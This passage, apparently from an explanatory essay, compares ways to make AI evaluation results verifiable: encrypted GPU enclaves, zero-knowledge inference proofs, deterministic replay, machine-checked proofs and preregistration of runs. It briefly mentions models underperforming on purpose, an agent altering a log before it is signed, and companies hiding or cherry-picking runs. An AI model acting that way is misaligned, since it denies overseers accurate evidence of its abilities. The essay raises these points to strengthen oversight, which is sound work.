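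Newer GPUs have their own encrypted mode, which adds much less overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of about 1.5% to 3% for a model with 229 billion parameters, though poorly configured software could raise it to 30% to 40%. They work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and did not test whether the protection holds.

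Readers still have to trust the hardware maker. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers have favoured speed over resistance to physical attacks, which is a serious weakness if the company being evaluated owns the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the run on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which signature to trust, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the model and the questions.

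### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a computation correctly while keeping its secret inputs hidden. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a fingerprint. The provider then runs the model, records the intermediate numbers, and encodes them so that even one false number changes much of the encoding. Random checks of the encoding will almost certainly expose a false computation, so the verifier does not need to repeat the computation or see the weights.

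Anthropic released such a system, FlashProve, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to process 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

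FlashProve works on at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and it proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most probable token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched that version's choices at every position. A company that wanted a provable score would therefore have to test the whole-number version, which might score differently from the model it sells. The verifier also needs the prompt and the reply. A third party that holds secret questions could check the proofs, but the public would have to trust it or get a further proof covering the questions and the grading.

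*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies, including the random choices between tokens, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving a 4,096-token reply from a 32-billion-parameter model takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. Proving 500 replies of this length would cost $32, take about 13 hours on one GPU and produce about 66 GiB of proofs. That is affordable for a question-and-answer test, but many agent runs are far longer than 16,384 tokens. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

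In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the whole-number version by checking random samples of the ordinary computation. If half of the computation is bad, 105 random samples all miss it with probability 0.5¹⁰⁵, so a provider is very unlikely to escape detection even after many retries. But by default the system tolerates cheating on just under half of the computation or the generated tokens. This may deter a provider from secretly switching to a cheaper model, but a test score could change completely if a better model wrote 49% of the tokens. Lowering the tolerance to 10% multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

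| System | Model | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave without a GPU, Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the GPU price |
| Enclave with GPUs, Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion | About 1.5% to 3% less speed |
| FlashProve, Help Net Security | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times the GPU time |
| Sable, Solberg | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the computing time |
| FlashProve-Next, Song | 0.6 billion | About 450 seconds of GPU time per proof |

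### Replaying the test later

Some evaluation materials need to stay secret only for a limited time. A company could publish cryptographic hashes of its model, test questions and transcripts now, leave exact copies with a third party, and agree on a date or condition for releasing them. Anyone could then check the released files against the hashes and rerun the test. This works for questions that an evaluator plans to retire, but not for material that stays dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon. It also doesn't help customers who choose a model before the release.

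Exact replay is difficult with ordinary software because of the same tiny numerical differences that make agent runs diverge at temperature 0. Computers round decimal numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, which can vary with how many requests the machine is handling. Solberg's version of the model uses whole numbers, so it gives identical results every time. It was slightly faster than a common compressed version of the same model when handling one request at a time, and generated text at 79% of that version's speed when handling 32 at once. For anyone who has the weights, replaying a test this way takes much less computation than proving it.

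### How a machine-checked proof differs

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every step. Anyone can rerun the checker, so readers do not have to trust OpenAI or even follow the argument. A slide presentation from Lean (2026) describes a team that verified and simplified a difficult proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze without fully understanding it.

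Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in words. If the Lean file defined 3-SAT or running time wrongly, the checker could accept a valid proof of something else. FlashProve has the same weakness. Its security proofs are in Lean, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code describe the same system, so people have to compare them by hand.

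A theorem is also true regardless of how many attempts it took to prove. OpenAI's AI could have failed ten thousand times first without weakening the refutation. But a benchmark score is much weaker evidence if it is the best of ten thousand runs, and even a perfect signature or proof for the winning run would not show whether there were others.

### What a perfect record leaves open

Hardware that signs an evaluation run can confirm which test ran, but people still have to judge whether the test was a good one. For example, a signed run of SWE-bench Verified would still reject correct fixes that did not use the name `get_annotation`.

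A signature also cannot show that the testers drew out the model's full abilities, or that the model didn't underperform on purpose. Experts can judge the testers' effort from a record of the prompts and computing limits, but Angulo and colleagues found that only 13% of the documents they reviewed reported how much effort testers made. They also point out that someone had altered the transcripts in the Hugging Face incident. If an agent changes a log before the hardware signs it, the false log will have a valid signature.

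A signature also doesn't show whether other runs were left out. A company could test 25 versions of a model in 25 enclaves and publish only the best result. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each enclave publishes a signed record when it starts, so an abandoned run might be detectable. But a company with its own copy of the test can first run it on ordinary machines, then use the enclave only when it expects a good score.

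### Registering runs in advance

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much choice a researcher can hide. The experiment tested whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's estimates, as it does people's, across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other settings. Depending on the combination, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative. Vaccaro proposes that researchers register the exact model version, the full prompts and the rules for excluding answers before they start, and say how many prompts they tried during development. The reporting form in *Evaluation Cards* also has evaluators state whether they registered a public, time-stamped plan before building the test. *Reproducibility* (2025) argued that AI research venues should require registration, which they did not do at the time.

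Registration exposes a company that announces five runs and reports one, but it does little against one that runs the test before registering it. A medical trial is hard to hide because it needs patients, doctors and months of work, whereas an extra AI run may take seconds and cost pennies. A register of AI runs can be complete only if every run requires something that an outsider controls.

A third party with the only copy of the questions could register each run before sending them to an enclave, and publish every result. The company might still have picked the best of 25 versions using its own private test, but luck on that test would not carry over to the third party's questions. The company could also take several outside tests and advertise only the best score, so the organisations that hold the questions would need a shared register of runs.

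Having a third party test the model on hidden questions works less well for dangerous abilities, where the company wants a low score. The company could privately try weak prompts and tools until it found a combination that made the model look harmless, which would probably lower the score on the hidden questions too. For these tests, the third party should choose the prompts, tools and computing limits as well as the questions.
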